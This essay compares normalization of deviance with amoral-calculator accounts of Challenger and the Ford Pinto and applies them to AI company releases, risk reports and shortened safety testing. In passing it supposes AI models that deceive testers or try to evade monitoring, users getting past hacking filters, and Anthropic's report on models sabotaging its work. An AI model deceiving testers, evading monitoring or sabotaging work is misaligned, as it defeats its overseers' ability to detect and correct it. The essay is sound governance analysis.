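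An amoral calculator breaks a rule when the expected gain exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of being penalized. A regulator can deter it by raising either the penalty or the chance, but doing so may backfire with a firm that wants to comply. Vaughan cites a review of several studies in which threats of punishment sometimes reduced compliance.

Most early accounts of *Challenger* treated NASA as an amoral calculator. Congress had underfunded the shuttle, which was supposed to earn money by launching commercial satellites, so more flights meant more income. Managers had apparently ignored their engineers and broken rules about reporting safety concerns to their superiors.

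The model has much less evidence behind it than its popularity suggests. Vaughan notes that researchers often assumed it but seldom tested it, because they rarely get to observe companies making decisions. One study that did test it examined 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies and found careful weighing of costs and benefits in only two. Public bodies do not work for profit, though, so companies may calculate more often. The best-known example of such calculation is the explicit pricing of harm associated with the Ford Pinto.

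More recent research has not settled the question. Simpson and van Rooij (2026), in *The Criminology of Regulation*, describe a review of 33 studies that followed companies over time. It found that rule-breaking was common, but that a small number of firms accounted for a disproportionate share of detected violations. Those firms may break rules because they calculate that it is profitable, or they may be badly run and keep failing in the same way, and a regulator cannot tell which from their violation records.

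### What Vaughan found in the files

Vaughan began with the amoral-calculator reading. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she says the commission's report seemed to describe "amoral, calculating managers who threw caution to the wind". She had been looking for an organization that broke rules to reach its goals, and NASA seemed a typical case. About halfway through a year of reading the testimony, she realised she had made "a tremendous mistake", as Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules* quotes her. NASA's documents showed that the actions the commission had described as violations followed NASA's rules. She concluded that the disaster came from "mistake, not misconduct".

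Kagan and Scholz's three images all explain why firms break rules. Vaughan had to explain how people who followed the rules approved a fatal launch, so none of the three fits this finding.

Her explanation starts with the engineers' growing belief that the damage was acceptable, which NASA's culture then supported. The agency valued quantitative analysis, a habit from the Apollo programme, and the engineers had numbers to show that the seals would hold. It also valued low costs and launching on time, which discouraged the engineers from stopping flights for the long tests that might have explained the damage. And it valued correct procedure, so people who had completed every required step felt sure of the result.

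Vaughan uses the term "structural secrecy" for the ways an organization's structure hides information without anyone intending it. The shuttle had 60 million parts, and senior reviewers could not study the evidence on each one. They relied on briefings from the engineers who worked on the part, and could challenge only what those engineers presented. NASA's reviewers tested each analysis hard but rarely exposed a wrong assumption behind it.

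Schedule pressure matters in both accounts. A calculating manager weighs it against the danger, but Vaughan thinks that at NASA it influenced managers and engineers before they consciously weighed anything, so a long halt hardly seemed a reasonable option.

### Does this excuse the managers?

In *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto* (1998), the philosopher Robert Allinson accuses Vaughan of doing just that. He argues that managers may have followed the rules, but urgent danger sometimes requires people to go beyond them. NASA's senior managers testified that they would have stopped the launch if they had known how strongly Thiokol's engineers objected. The middle managers who knew were not required to tell them, and did not.

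Allinson also draws on evidence in Vaughan's own book. Top administrators cut the budget for safety staff, reduced testing and ignored outside reviewers who warned that the shuttle was not ready for routine operation. NASA had chosen Thiokol's booster even though its design ranked last of four on engineering. Allinson thinks calling these decisions "mistakes" makes them sound like harmless slips.

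The objection to the word "mistake" is weak if the word has Reason's meaning, the sound execution of a bad plan. Reason's term describes what someone intended, so a mistake can still be careless or blameworthy. Allinson's evidence about the administrators is harder to answer. The engineers who assessed the seals may have sincerely believed in them, but someone had decided to cut safety staff and testing. Those decisions created latent conditions, and they look more like deliberate trade-offs than the decision to launch does. Vaughan's account explains the beliefs of the people closest to the boosters better than the choices of the people above them.

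NASA's estimates of the danger had also drifted far from the evidence. Allinson reports that management put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per launch. At that rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for more than 270 years and expect to lose only one. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, estimated the chance at about 1 in 100 based on past performance. NASA also claimed that the seals had a threefold safety margin because erosion had gone only a third of the way through. Feynman rejected this, arguing that if a normal load cracks a bridge's beam a third of the way through, the design has failed, even if the bridge is still standing.

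The 24 safe flights before the *Challenger* accident were very weak evidence about which estimate was right. At Feynman's estimate of 1 in 100 per launch, the chance of 24 successes in a row is 0.99²⁴, or about 79 per cent. At NASA's estimate of 1 in 100,000, it is almost 100 per cent. The erosion was much better evidence, because it showed that the seals were not working as designed.

Nobody told the crew about the engineers' warning. Even if every manager sincerely believed the risk was acceptable, they were risking the crew's lives, not their own. Vaughan's account helps explain why the managers did not think to ask the crew, but it does not justify their failure to ask.

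Punishing rule-breakers would have changed little if managers were following the rules. A rule requiring any engineer's objection to be reported to the agency's senior managers might have prevented the launch, since they said they would have acted on it. An independent official with the power to stop a launch might also have prevented it.

### Can the account be refuted?

The files could have disproved Vaughan's claim about *Challenger* if they had shown that managers broke rules or wrote private notes contradicting their official assessments. She expected to find violations and did not, which is a better test than looking for evidence of a theory she already held.

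The general claim that organizations in many industries drift towards disaster in this way is harder to test. As with Reason's latent conditions, investigators who look for normalization after a disaster will usually find it, but they rarely study organizations that tolerate anomalies and never have an accident.

Sedlar and colleagues reviewed 33 papers that apply the idea of normalization of deviance to industries such as oil, healthcare and rail. Most are conceptual articles or use accident reports and case studies, and few contain new data. The reviewers combined the papers' claims into a model in which production pressure, leadership, culture and badly designed procedures cause people to lose their sense of risk. They call the model preliminary and untested, and note that only one person coded the papers.

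The review also cannot show how common normalization is, because it covers only papers that already used the concept. It would have left out a study of a refinery where workers kept reporting anomalies and managers kept fixing them. Among the papers it included, eight of the nine on process industries, such as oil and chemicals, described people losing their sense of risk, but only three of the 14 on healthcare did.

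Researchers came closer to a test by counting the anomalies that NASA recorded on each shuttle mission. Reports declined before both *Challenger* and the loss of the shuttle *Columbia* in 2003. Better maintenance could also cause such a decline, but before *Columbia* one problem clearly persisted while NASA's concern about it fell. Insulating foam had broken off the fuel tank on at least 30 earlier missions, and a few months before the disaster NASA downgraded foam loss from an in-flight anomaly to a lesser category. A piece of foam then made the hole in *Columbia*'s wing that destroyed the shuttle.

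Normalization also predicts that standards will loosen as time passes without an accident and tighten after one, whatever happens to profits. If firms instead weigh profit against the risk of punishment, standards should loosen when a shortcut becomes more profitable or punishment less likely. Researchers could compare these predictions across many firms. They would also need to study organizations that handle danger well. Vaughan has since studied air traffic control, and the biographical note in Vaughan (2024) calls her book on it her "negative case" because controllers mostly get it right.

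### The two accounts applied to AI releases

The invented AI company's framework requires filters against hacking requests once a model can break into ten of its forty practice networks. Suppose three successive models break into 12, 17 and 24. After each release, some users get past the filters, a few more each time, but nobody does serious damage.

If the company is an amoral calculator, its executives know that the next leak could be serious but expect most of the harm to fall on strangers. They compare the likely fines with the revenue and release the model. If the company has normalized the leaks, its reviewers honestly record them as a known and acceptable problem. They compare each new model's leaks with the last model's and conclude that little has changed. By the third release, they accept a failure rate they would have rejected at the first.

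Penalties work much better on executives who knowingly weigh the danger than on reviewers who have persuaded themselves it is tiny. Suppose a release is worth $50 million and a disaster would cost the company $2 billion. Executives who put the chance of disaster at 1 in 20 face an expected cost of $100 million, so they would hold back if they were calculating. Reviewers who believe the chance is 1 in 10,000 see an expected cost of only $200,000. Multiplying the penalty by ten raises that expected cost to $2 million, still far below $50 million. A large penalty might still help by prompting the company to pay someone to check the 1 in 10,000 estimate.

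In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue that AI companies are prone to normalizing deviance. They take four mechanisms from research on earlier disasters and find signs of each in the companies that build the most capable models.

They attribute production pressure to competition between companies and between the United States and China. They say that people who urge caution must now prove that a model is dangerous, as Thiokol's engineers had to prove that the seals were unsafe. This would be important if true, but they support it mainly with general writing on AI races, most of it from 2014 to 2018, which cannot show what happens when a particular company discusses a release. Better evidence will come from individual launches.

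The next mechanism is false assurance from past success. A model passes its tests, the company releases it, nothing terrible happens, and staff treat this as proof that both the model and the tests were good. Barkett and colleagues call this inference logically invalid, though the shuttle figures suggest it is very weak rather than invalid. It is weaker still for AI, because NASA flew much the same boosters each time, while each new model may be able to do things its predecessor could not. The security researcher Johann Rehberger made a similar point about AI products in a December 2025 essay, quoted in Willison's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. He argued that companies let unreliable models take consequential actions with less and less human oversight because "it worked last time".

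Structural secrecy arises because safety researchers, product teams and executives work apart, with different incentives. Barkett and colleagues cite safety researchers who left AI companies and said publicly that their employers put products first. These statements show that the researchers disagreed with decisions, but not whether executives never heard the warnings, which would be structural secrecy, or heard them and went ahead. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) draw a related lesson from *Challenger*, where people scattered across NASA and its contractors knew about the danger but the organization never put their knowledge together. They believe that constantly rushed work and a reluctance to hear bad news, both common in the technology industry, create the same risk in AI.

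The last mechanism is the weakening of independent oversight. Barkett and colleagues compare AI companies with Boeing, whose own employees did much of the safety certification for the 737 MAX on behalf of the US aviation regulator. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019. Barkett and colleagues point out that AI companies also certify themselves. This is the best supported of the four claims, because anyone can check it against the published frameworks. But "erosion" describes the AI companies' situation poorly, because they started with very little outside oversight, whereas aviation had an established regulator that delegated work.

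Barkett and colleagues admit that they have no proof of normalization at AI companies. Researchers' departures and revisions to safety frameworks are consistent with it, but equally consistent with companies learning and adapting in difficult conditions. To tell which is happening, they suggest checking whether revisions follow new safety findings or competitors' moves. They also concede that the full evidence for normalization exists only after a disaster, and that engineers can measure an eroded O-ring far more easily than an AI model's tendency to misbehave. AI companies talk about their risks much more openly than NASA or Boeing did. The three disasters the paper studies, including the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island, can show how the mechanisms work but not how often they lead to failure.

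The Challenger analogy is also limited because AI companies often have no baseline to drift from. NASA's engineers had a design that did not allow for O-ring erosion, so any erosion was a deviation. If a new AI model sometimes deceives its testers, staff may have no agreed standard for how much is too much. They can set a bad standard at the start without drifting from a good one. A threshold written down before anyone knows the next model's score would at least make later drift visible.

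### What evidence from inside a company would show

An investigator with access to a company's files could begin by comparing private messages with the official risk assessment. If the company has normalized the danger, the two should largely agree, because people believe what they sign. If executives privately call a model dangerous when the assessment is that it is safe, they have seen the danger and are hiding it. A comparison of likely fines with expected revenue would also suggest this, although companies estimate legal costs for ordinary reasons too.

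The history of a single warning sign would also help. Suppose testers first describe a model's attempts to evade monitoring as a reason to delay, later as a known issue, and finally leave them out of the report. The company learned if the attempts became rarer because engineers fixed the cause, but it probably normalized them if the test logs show that they continued at the same rate. An AI company can check this more easily than NASA could, because it can keep its old models and test logs and count the attempts again.

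The investigator should also check whether each objection reached the person who made the decision, and how that person responded. If an objection never arrived, the likely cause is structural secrecy, and a direct route to the top would help. If the executive read it and answered that earlier models had caused no trouble, that suggests normalization. If the executive agreed with it but said that a competitor was about to launch, calculation is more likely, and the case for outside enforcement is stronger.

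Such records are weaker evidence when they contain nothing incriminating. Executives who expect a lawsuit may avoid writing down their fears, so the files of a company that knowingly took a risk can look like those of one that sincerely believed it was safe. Different accounts may also fit people at different levels of the same organization. This may have been true at NASA, where administrators chose to cut safety staff and engineers came to trust the seals. Investigators would learn most from messages people wrote before they expected an investigation, but those messages are available only if the company has kept them and someone has the authority to demand them.

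## The Ford Pinto and the explicit pricing of risk

People usually cite a seven-page Ford memorandum as proof that firms can be amoral calculators, accepting deaths when preventing them costs more. Ford put the Pinto, a small and cheap car, into production in August 1970. Its petrol tank sat behind the rear axle, about six inches from the bumper, and some Pintos caught fire when hit from behind. In the memorandum, two Ford employees valued a death by burning at $200,000 and concluded that a safety change costing $11 per vehicle was not worth making.

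### The story in "Pinto Madness"

Most people know the case through Mark Dowie's 1977 *Mother Jones* article "Pinto Madness". In his account, Ford was losing small-car buyers to Volkswagen, and its president, Lee Iacocca, wanted the Pinto on sale as a 1971 model. Ford normally took about 43 months to develop a car but allowed just under 25 for the Pinto. To save time, it began making the factory tools, an 18-month job, while engineers were still designing the car. Iacocca also insisted that the Pinto weigh no more than 2,000 pounds and cost no more than $2,000.

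Before production began, Ford ran 11 crash tests at an average of 31 miles per hour. The tank stayed intact in only three, and in each of those engineers had added a plastic shield costing about a dollar, a piece of steel, or a rubber lining inside the tank. Ford sold the Pinto without any of these changes. It then lobbied for eight years against Standard 301, a federal rule limiting fuel leaks in crashes. Dowie estimated that fires had killed between 500 and 900 people who would otherwise have survived their crashes. He argued that Ford had not changed the car because paying the victims cost less.

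### The sums in the memorandum

In their 1973 memorandum, E. F. Grush and C. S. Saunby compared the cost of the change with the value of the harm it would prevent.

| | Number | Value or cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths by burning | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Serious burns | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| **Harm prevented** | | | **$49.5 million** |
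| Cars | 11 million | $11 | $121.0 million |
| Light trucks | 1.5 million | $11 | $16.5 million |
| **Cost of the change** | | | **$137.5 million** |

The change cost nearly three times as much as the harm, but this result depends on a few doubtful inputs. Dowie cited a burn specialist who estimated ten serious burns for every death, while Grush and Saunby had assumed one. With 1,800 burns, the harm comes to $158 million, which is more than the cost of the change even at $200,000 per death. Dowie also found that the rubber lining cost $5.08 per car. At that price, 12.5 million linings would cost $63.5 million, which is still more than the original estimate of the harm.

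The result of Ford's calculation depends most on the value it gives to a death. In *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, the economist W. Kip Viscusi (2015) argues that companies should use the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from the extra pay people accept for dangerous work. If each of 10,000 workers accepts an extra $910 a year for a 1 in 10,000 chance of being killed, together they receive $9.1 million for one expected death. The US Department of Transportation was using that figure when he wrote. It is roughly $1.7 million in 1973 prices, so preventing the 180 deaths alone would have been worth more than $300 million. The costs and benefits in the memorandum break even at only about $690,000 per death. People were poorer in 1973 and would probably have accepted less for the same risk, but Ford's figure would still have been much too low.

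### What the memorandum was for

Grush and Saunby wrote their memorandum in response to a safety rule that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, was considering. Ford sent the memorandum to the government as part of its case against the rule. Grush and Saunby were not deciding whether to repair the Pinto. Their calculations also cannot explain the car's design, because it had already been on sale for about three years.

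The sums concerned rollovers, not rear-end collisions. Mother Jones (1977) printed them under a heading that referred to a rollover test, in which testers turn a crashed car over and measure how much fuel leaks. Dowie claimed that the same change would also have helped in rear-end collisions, but Grush and Saunby had not estimated that. Their sums covered 12.5 million vehicles, roughly a year's sales by the whole American industry, whereas Ford made about half a million Pintos a year.

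Sources differ on where Ford got the $200,000 figure. Viscusi thinks Ford took it from typical court awards to the families of people killed. Dowie traced it to a 1972 NHTSA report that valued a life at $200,725, though he added that the car industry had pressed the agency to produce a number. The near match between the two figures supports Dowie's account. Both methods rest mainly on lost earnings, so they leave out most of what people would pay to stay alive.

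Gary Schwartz, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, set out these corrections in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). WardsAuto, a trade publication that had itself repeated the popular story, summarised them. One of his points is that Grush and Saunby did not estimate what Ford would have to pay in lawsuits. They counted deaths and injuries to anyone, as a regulator would, whereas an amoral calculator counts only the costs that fall on itself. If Ford expected to compensate only some victims, a calculation of its own costs would have favoured safety even less than theirs did.

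The memorandum was not impartial, since Ford opposed the rule and its employees chose inputs that supported the company's position. It is good evidence of how Ford lobbied but weak evidence of how it designed the Pinto.

### Was there ever a decision?

The death toll was also much smaller than Dowie believed. Schwartz cited federal investigators, who counted 27 people killed in Pinto rear-end fires. That count may be too low, because the national register of fatal crashes began only in 1975, but missing records are unlikely to account for several hundred deaths.

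The Pinto was not unusually deadly overall. Danley's *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005) reports Schwartz's finding that the car's death rate from all causes was 8.7 per cent below the average for other subcompacts in 1975 and 4.7 per cent below it in 1976. Each year there were 7.0 fatal accidents involving fire per million Pintos, against 7.3 per million for small cars generally.

Lee and Ermann (1999), in *Pinto 'madness' as a flawed landmark narrative*, examined Ford's documents, interviewed people involved, and concluded that nobody made a "decision" to sell an unsafe car. They describe the Pinto as the routine product of separate departments, each doing its own job within an industry and a regulatory system that accepted such cars. Their account resembles Vaughan's account of *Challenger*, though Ford's engineers had seen fuel tanks rupture in tests before the company sold the first Pinto.

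Dennis Gioia, who later taught management, joined Ford in 1972 and soon became its recall coordinator. In *Pinto Fires and Personal Ethics* (1992) he recalled receiving reports of burned Pintos and voting with his colleagues against a recall. They had many possible recalls to consider, so they looked for faults that happened often and had a clear cause, such as a part that kept breaking. A few fires after collisions did not fit that pattern. Gioia drove a Pinto himself and sold it to his sister, which suggests he did not think it was a firetrap. He later taught that Ford had been obliged to recall the car, but said he had felt no strong obligation to do so while he worked there.

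In Reason's terms, Gioia made a rule-based mistake. His account deserves some caution because he was explaining his own conduct years later, but it suggests a remedy that has nothing to do with punishing greed. If the recall office had routinely compared field reports with the old crash tests, it would have had an explanation for the fires.

### What remains against Ford

Average death rates do not show that the Pinto's fuel tank was safe, because a car can be safe in most crashes and still be dangerous in one kind. For rear-end crashes with fire, Danley gives a death rate for 1975 to 1980 of 2.74 for the Pinto and 2.24 for comparable cars, a difference of about 22 per cent. The Volkswagen Beetle, which had no tank at the back, widened this gap by lowering the rate for the other cars, while the improved Pintos sold from 1977 narrowed it by lowering the Pinto's. The Chevrolet Vega, a direct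 rival, also passed rear-end tests that the Pinto failed.

In 1972 a Pinto stalled on a Californian motorway and caught fire when another car hit it. The driver, Lily Gray, died, and her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe burns. In 1978 a jury in *Grimshaw v. Ford* ordered Ford to pay $125 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish rather than compensate. The judge cut this to $3.5 million. Schwartz criticised the myth of the Pinto case but thought the verdict against Ford was plausible. The company had test results that showed the car's weakness, and it had cheap ways to reduce the danger.

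However, the trial and magazine evidence is not fully independent. Harley Copp, who had run Ford's crash-testing programme and was a key figure in the Grimshaw case, told Schwartz that he had also been a major source for Dowie.

In June 1978, after NHTSA found the fuel system defective, Ford agreed to recall about 1.4 million Pintos and similar Mercury Bobcats. It fitted a longer filler pipe, a better seal on the cap and a plastic shield in front of the tank. The shield did the same job as the one-dollar part that had protected the tank in a test before the Pinto went on sale.

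Two months later, three teenage girls died in Indiana when a van struck their Pinto. Prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide, a rare criminal case against a company over a product. Epstein, a law professor at the University of Chicago, writes that Ford had the trial moved about fifty miles to the small town of Winamac because of local hostility. The jury acquitted the company in 1980. Danley points out that the jurors had to decide a narrow question about Ford's handling of the recall, so the acquittal is little evidence of whether the tank was safe.

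Ford broke no federal rule by selling the early Pintos, because no rule on rear-end fuel leaks applied until the 1977 models. Reason's definition of a violation therefore does not cover the design, even if everyone at Ford had understood the danger. The 1977 Pinto passed its test, and a NHTSA engineer noticed only one change from the previous year's car, the plastic shield. Enforcement worked on the Pinto once there was a standard, but the standard's wider benefit is less certain. NHTSA estimated in 1983 that it prevented 400 deaths a year across all passenger cars for $8.50 per vehicle, but in 1990 the agency found that the standard had reduced fires and found no effect on deaths.

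### Do juries punish the writing?

A company that writes down the price of a life gives its opponents strong evidence in court. Viscusi tested how much this matters in two experiments with almost 700 people eligible for jury service. Each read about a fatal accident caused by a car's electrical system. The manufacturer could have prevented ten expected deaths by spending $40 million, or $400 per vehicle, but had not done so. A court had already awarded the victim's family $800,000 in compensation. After receiving standard legal instructions, participants said whether they would add punitive damages, and how much. Different groups read different accounts of what the company had done beforehand.

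| What the company had done | Favoured punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis; it thought any risk was not significant | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $800,000, the court award | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $3 million, NHTSA's figure | No lower | $10 million |
| Analysis by an engineer, which the company ignored | 89% | $3 million |
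| Analysis, with an explanation of how such studies had improved safety | 76% | $1 million |

The third company had acted correctly by NHTSA's standard at the time, since the change cost $4 million per life saved. Participants fined it ten times as much as the company that had never done the calculation. Viscusi suspects they treated the $3 million as a starting point and felt a punishment had to exceed it.

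The experiments do not isolate the effect of writing down an analysis, though. The company without an analysis believed that the risk was small, while the companies with one knew how many people would probably die. Participants may have been punishing that knowledge, as the law often does. Most of them also wanted to punish the company without an analysis, so avoiding analysis reduced the size of the penalty more than the chance of one. They were also mock jurors with no real defendant, and no judge could cut their awards as Ford's judge did.

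Viscusi thinks General Motors (GM) learned not to put its safety trade-offs in writing. In 2014 it began recalling cars whose faulty ignition switches it had linked to 13 deaths, and regulators fined it $35 million, the legal maximum, for failing to report the defect. GM had told staff in a memorandum to keep words such as "defect", "safety", "dangerous", "powder keg" and "Titanic" out of their reports, and its officials had classed the switch as a matter of customer convenience. The company's own 315-page investigation mentioned no study that weighed the cost of a repair against the lives at risk.

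Such a study would have supported a recall. Thirteen deaths at $9.1 million each come to $118 million, which is more than the estimated recall cost of $100 million. The administrator of GM's compensation fund later accepted 50 death claims. Viscusi adds that a penalty should be higher when a firm is likely to escape detection. If GM had only a one in ten chance of being caught, it would have taken a fine of about $1.2 billion to deter it.

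He concedes that nobody has established that earlier verdicts caused GM's silence. The banned words show a fear of lawsuits, which any large manufacturer might have, with or without the Pinto. His evidence from real trials is also selective. Half of the punitive awards of $100 million or more against car makers involved a risk analysis, but companies may have done many other analyses that never reached a court. The incentive to stay quiet is real, and GM seems to have acted on something like it in its memorandum. But it is unknown how often firms have given up the analysis itself, rather than its more colourful vocabulary.

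As a partial remedy, Viscusi proposes that plaintiffs be barred from using a company's cost-benefit analysis against it if the analysis follows the government's method and values lives as the government does. The company would lose this protection if the analysis favoured a safety measure that the company then left out. This would reward honest analysis, but only where regulators have an accepted method for checking it.

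### AI leaders who state the odds

Ford's memorandum became a scandal because outsiders thought they had caught a company pricing deaths in private. Leaders of AI companies talk about far larger harms in public. In February 2025 Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes Grok, told the podcaster Joe Rogan that there was "only a 20% chance of annihilation". In June Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that the underlying risk was "pretty high", although he expected people to unite against it as it became clearer. At an Axios conference in September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 per cent. His January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* calls humanity's odds good if people act decisively and carefully. This is more hopeful but conditional, so he may not have changed his mind.

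All three continued to build more capable models. A probability of disaster is only one input to a calculation, so this is weaker evidence of an amoral calculator than it may seem on its own. Grush and Saunby had a number of deaths, a value for each and the cost of preventing them. Musk and Amodei gave no value for the harm, no estimate of the benefits and, most importantly, no estimate of how much the odds would change if their own companies stopped.

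The same behaviour could be reckless or defensible, depending on that last number. Suppose an executive thinks the chance of catastrophe is 25 per cent and that his company's withdrawal would reduce it to 15. Continuing adds ten percentage points of risk for everyone alive. If he thinks rivals would take its place and the chance would stay at 25 per cent, his company adds almost nothing, and he may even believe that its presence helps. AI leaders tend to make the second argument, which is convenient for them. Their competitors can make it too, so each company can consider its own contribution negligible while together they create the whole risk.

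Pricing even a small part of that risk shows why a company's contribution to it matters. A 1 per cent chance of a disaster that kills one person in a thousand worldwide amounts to 80,000 expected deaths, or about $730 billion at the American figure of $9.1 million per death. A company that adds one tenth of that risk imposes an expected cost of $73 billion, nearly all of it on outsiders.

The statements are better evidence of candour than of calculation. They expose the speakers to criticism, invite regulation and would make it very hard to plead ignorance after a disaster. They may also help the companies, since a product that could end the world sounds powerful to investors and a worried founder sounds responsible to recruits, but a statement can be both sincere and useful to the speaker. Musk was candid but offered hardly any calculation when he said, at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025,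 that he had somewhat reconciled himself to the possibility that AI would turn out badly, because he would at least like to be alive to see it.

### Risk reports as written acceptance

Published risk reports resemble Ford's memorandum more closely, because a company writes them about its own products. In October 2025 Anthropic released a pilot report on the danger that its models might sabotage its work or otherwise act against its intentions. It judged the risk of such behaviour contributing to a catastrophe "very low, but not completely negligible". Its February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 reached much the same conclusion. Anthropic had identified a danger of mass harm, judged the remaining risk small enough to accept, and kept the models in use.

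Anthropic explicitly accepts the risk but does not put a number on it. "Very low" could mean one in a thousand or one in a million, and a reader cannot tell which, or what level would have led Anthropic to withdraw a model. Estimates of the same risk can differ that widely, as they did in Feynman's dispute with NASA over the shuttle, where the two sides were a factor of a thousand apart. Anthropic might reasonably reply that an exact figure would be falsely precise, because Grush and Saunby could start from records of real crashes and nobody has records of AI catastrophes.

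Publishing a risk report still lets outsiders criticise the reasoning while the model is in use, instead of finding it in a lawsuit years later. Ford's critics could not see its crash tests before people died. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed Anthropic's pilot report and broadly agreed with its assessment of the risk while disputing parts of the argument.

If Viscusi is right about jurors, the AI companies that are most open about risk may also face the most liability. After a serious accident, a lawyer could quote a phrase like "not completely negligible" much as Ford's critics quoted $200,000, and a rival that had written nothing might pay less in damages. Viscusi's safe harbour would be hard to apply, because regulators have no agreed way to estimate the chance that a model will cause a disaster, and a company could gain protection by choosing a low number.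 Requiring every developer to publish a report would work better. Companies would no longer gain by staying silent, and the rule could oblige each one to state what its own release adds to the danger and what result would make it stop.

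## Shortened safety testing before GPT-4o and later models

A risk report depends on the tests behind it, and a launch date can limit the time for those tests. OpenAI published its first rules for testing dangerous capabilities in December 2023. GPT-4o, launched in May 2024, was its first major chance to apply them. Two months later, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed the tests into a single week.

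### The launch of GPT-4o

Three people told the Post anonymously that OpenAI's leaders set the launch date and that members of the safety team felt pressured to rush the tests to meet it. "We basically failed at the process," one of them said. The company had invited staff to a party to celebrate the launch before testing began.

Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokesperson, replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but accepted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. She said OpenAI had tested the model extensively and held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work. Speaking anonymously, a representative of the preparedness team, which was responsible for the tests, agreed that they took one week and that the timing was "squeezed", but said a week was enough to complete them.

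Both sides may be right. Testers can finish every test on a list and still have no time to investigate an odd result or repeat a test with better tools. The staff expected GPT-4o to pass, but many were dismayed that OpenAI seemed to treat its new procedure as an afterthought. William Saunders, an engineer who had resigned in February 2024, described a pattern of rushing safety work to meet a shipping date, so the pressure probably predated GPT-4o.

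The preparedness team had tried to plan for the short testing period. In April its representative agreed with senior executives that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would instead launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team also held dry runs and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, so that it could start testing as soon as the model arrived. The fallback was a real safeguard, but it didn't allow for delaying the launch. It could work only if a week was long enough for the tests to reveal a problem and for the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results and advises OpenAI's leaders, to recognise it. The team had warned the group to expect limited time.

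The single week also covers only part of the testing. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, a public safety report on the model, describes more than 100 outside "red teamers", people who deliberately try to make a model misbehave. They tested successive versions from early March to late June 2024. This supports Held's claim that the testing was extensive, but the red teamers' work continued for more than a month after the model's public release.

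### A situational violation without a violation

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), then in force, committed the company to test its models as often as needed to catch any significant change in their abilities, and to release only those whose risk, after safeguards, was "medium" or lower on a four-level scale. The framework set no minimum time for the tests or for the advisory group's review. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he chose, made the final decision and could do so without the group, although the board could reverse the decision.

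On the public evidence, OpenAI broke none of these rules by testing for a week. If a week was too short to find out what the model could do, the company may have met the rules only technically, but outsiders cannot tell whether this happened. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London, told the Post that the public has no meaningful assurance that companies follow their internal policies faithfully or use credible methods.

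The testers were in a similar position to British Rail's shunters, who could not couple certain wagons without standing where the rules forbade them to stand. Someone else had set the testers' conditions, and they could do the job only by hurrying. GPT-4o's testing had the causes of a situational violation, but the testers, unlike the shunters, broke no written rule.

If the framework had required four weeks of testing, a one-week test would have been a violation. For the testers it would have been a situational violation, but that term would fit OpenAI's leaders much less well, because they had chosen the release date and could have moved it. They had also foreseen that business pressure could strain the company's procedures, and the framework called for a safety drill at least once a year partly to test for this.

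### From months to days

After the GPT-4o launch, Held said OpenAI had committed to allowing more time in future. The preparedness representative recalled the team's reaction as "Let's not do it again."

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI, which had once allowed months for safety testing, now allowed days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). The report concerned o3, which OpenAI was about to release. One tester, quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, said this was a time to be "more cautious, not less". According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, people involved said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with competitors such as Meta, Google and xAI.

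The newspaper compared this shorter testing with that of GPT-4, which OpenAI tested for up to six months before releasing it in 2023. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* repeats a source's claim that testers found dangerous capabilities in GPT-4 only after two months. This is weaker evidence against testing for only a few days than it seems, because OpenAI had no framework when it tested GPT-4 and its testers were probably still inventing many of the tests. Repeating a test may take far less time than devising it.

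Outside testers give better evidence because they give their names and describe what they didn't do. METR received an earlier version of GPT-4.5 a week before OpenAI released the model in February 2025. Two months later, TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time* reported METR's statement that it had tested o3 in a relatively short time and only with simple scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. METR expected that o3 could score higher if testers put in more effort.

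So METR probably underestimated o3's abilities. Most rushed tests will underestimate a model, since testers in a hurry are more likely to miss an ability than to find one that isn't there. A low score also means fewer safeguards and an earlier launch, so these errors tend to suit the company's schedule.

On 15 April 2025, days after the Financial Times report, OpenAI replaced its rules with a new *Preparedness Framework* (2025). It requires automated tests of every covered model before release. Deeper tests, such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts, take place only if the Safety Advisory Group asks for them. Like the old version, the new one sets no minimum time for testing. The first model OpenAI released under it was o3. Testers had done at least some of their work on o3 under the old rules, which would also have allowed a short test, but the new rules made a short test the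 standard procedure.

### Late and missing safety reports

Outsiders rarely know how long a test took, but they can see when a company publishes the results. In 2025, several companies published results late or not at all.

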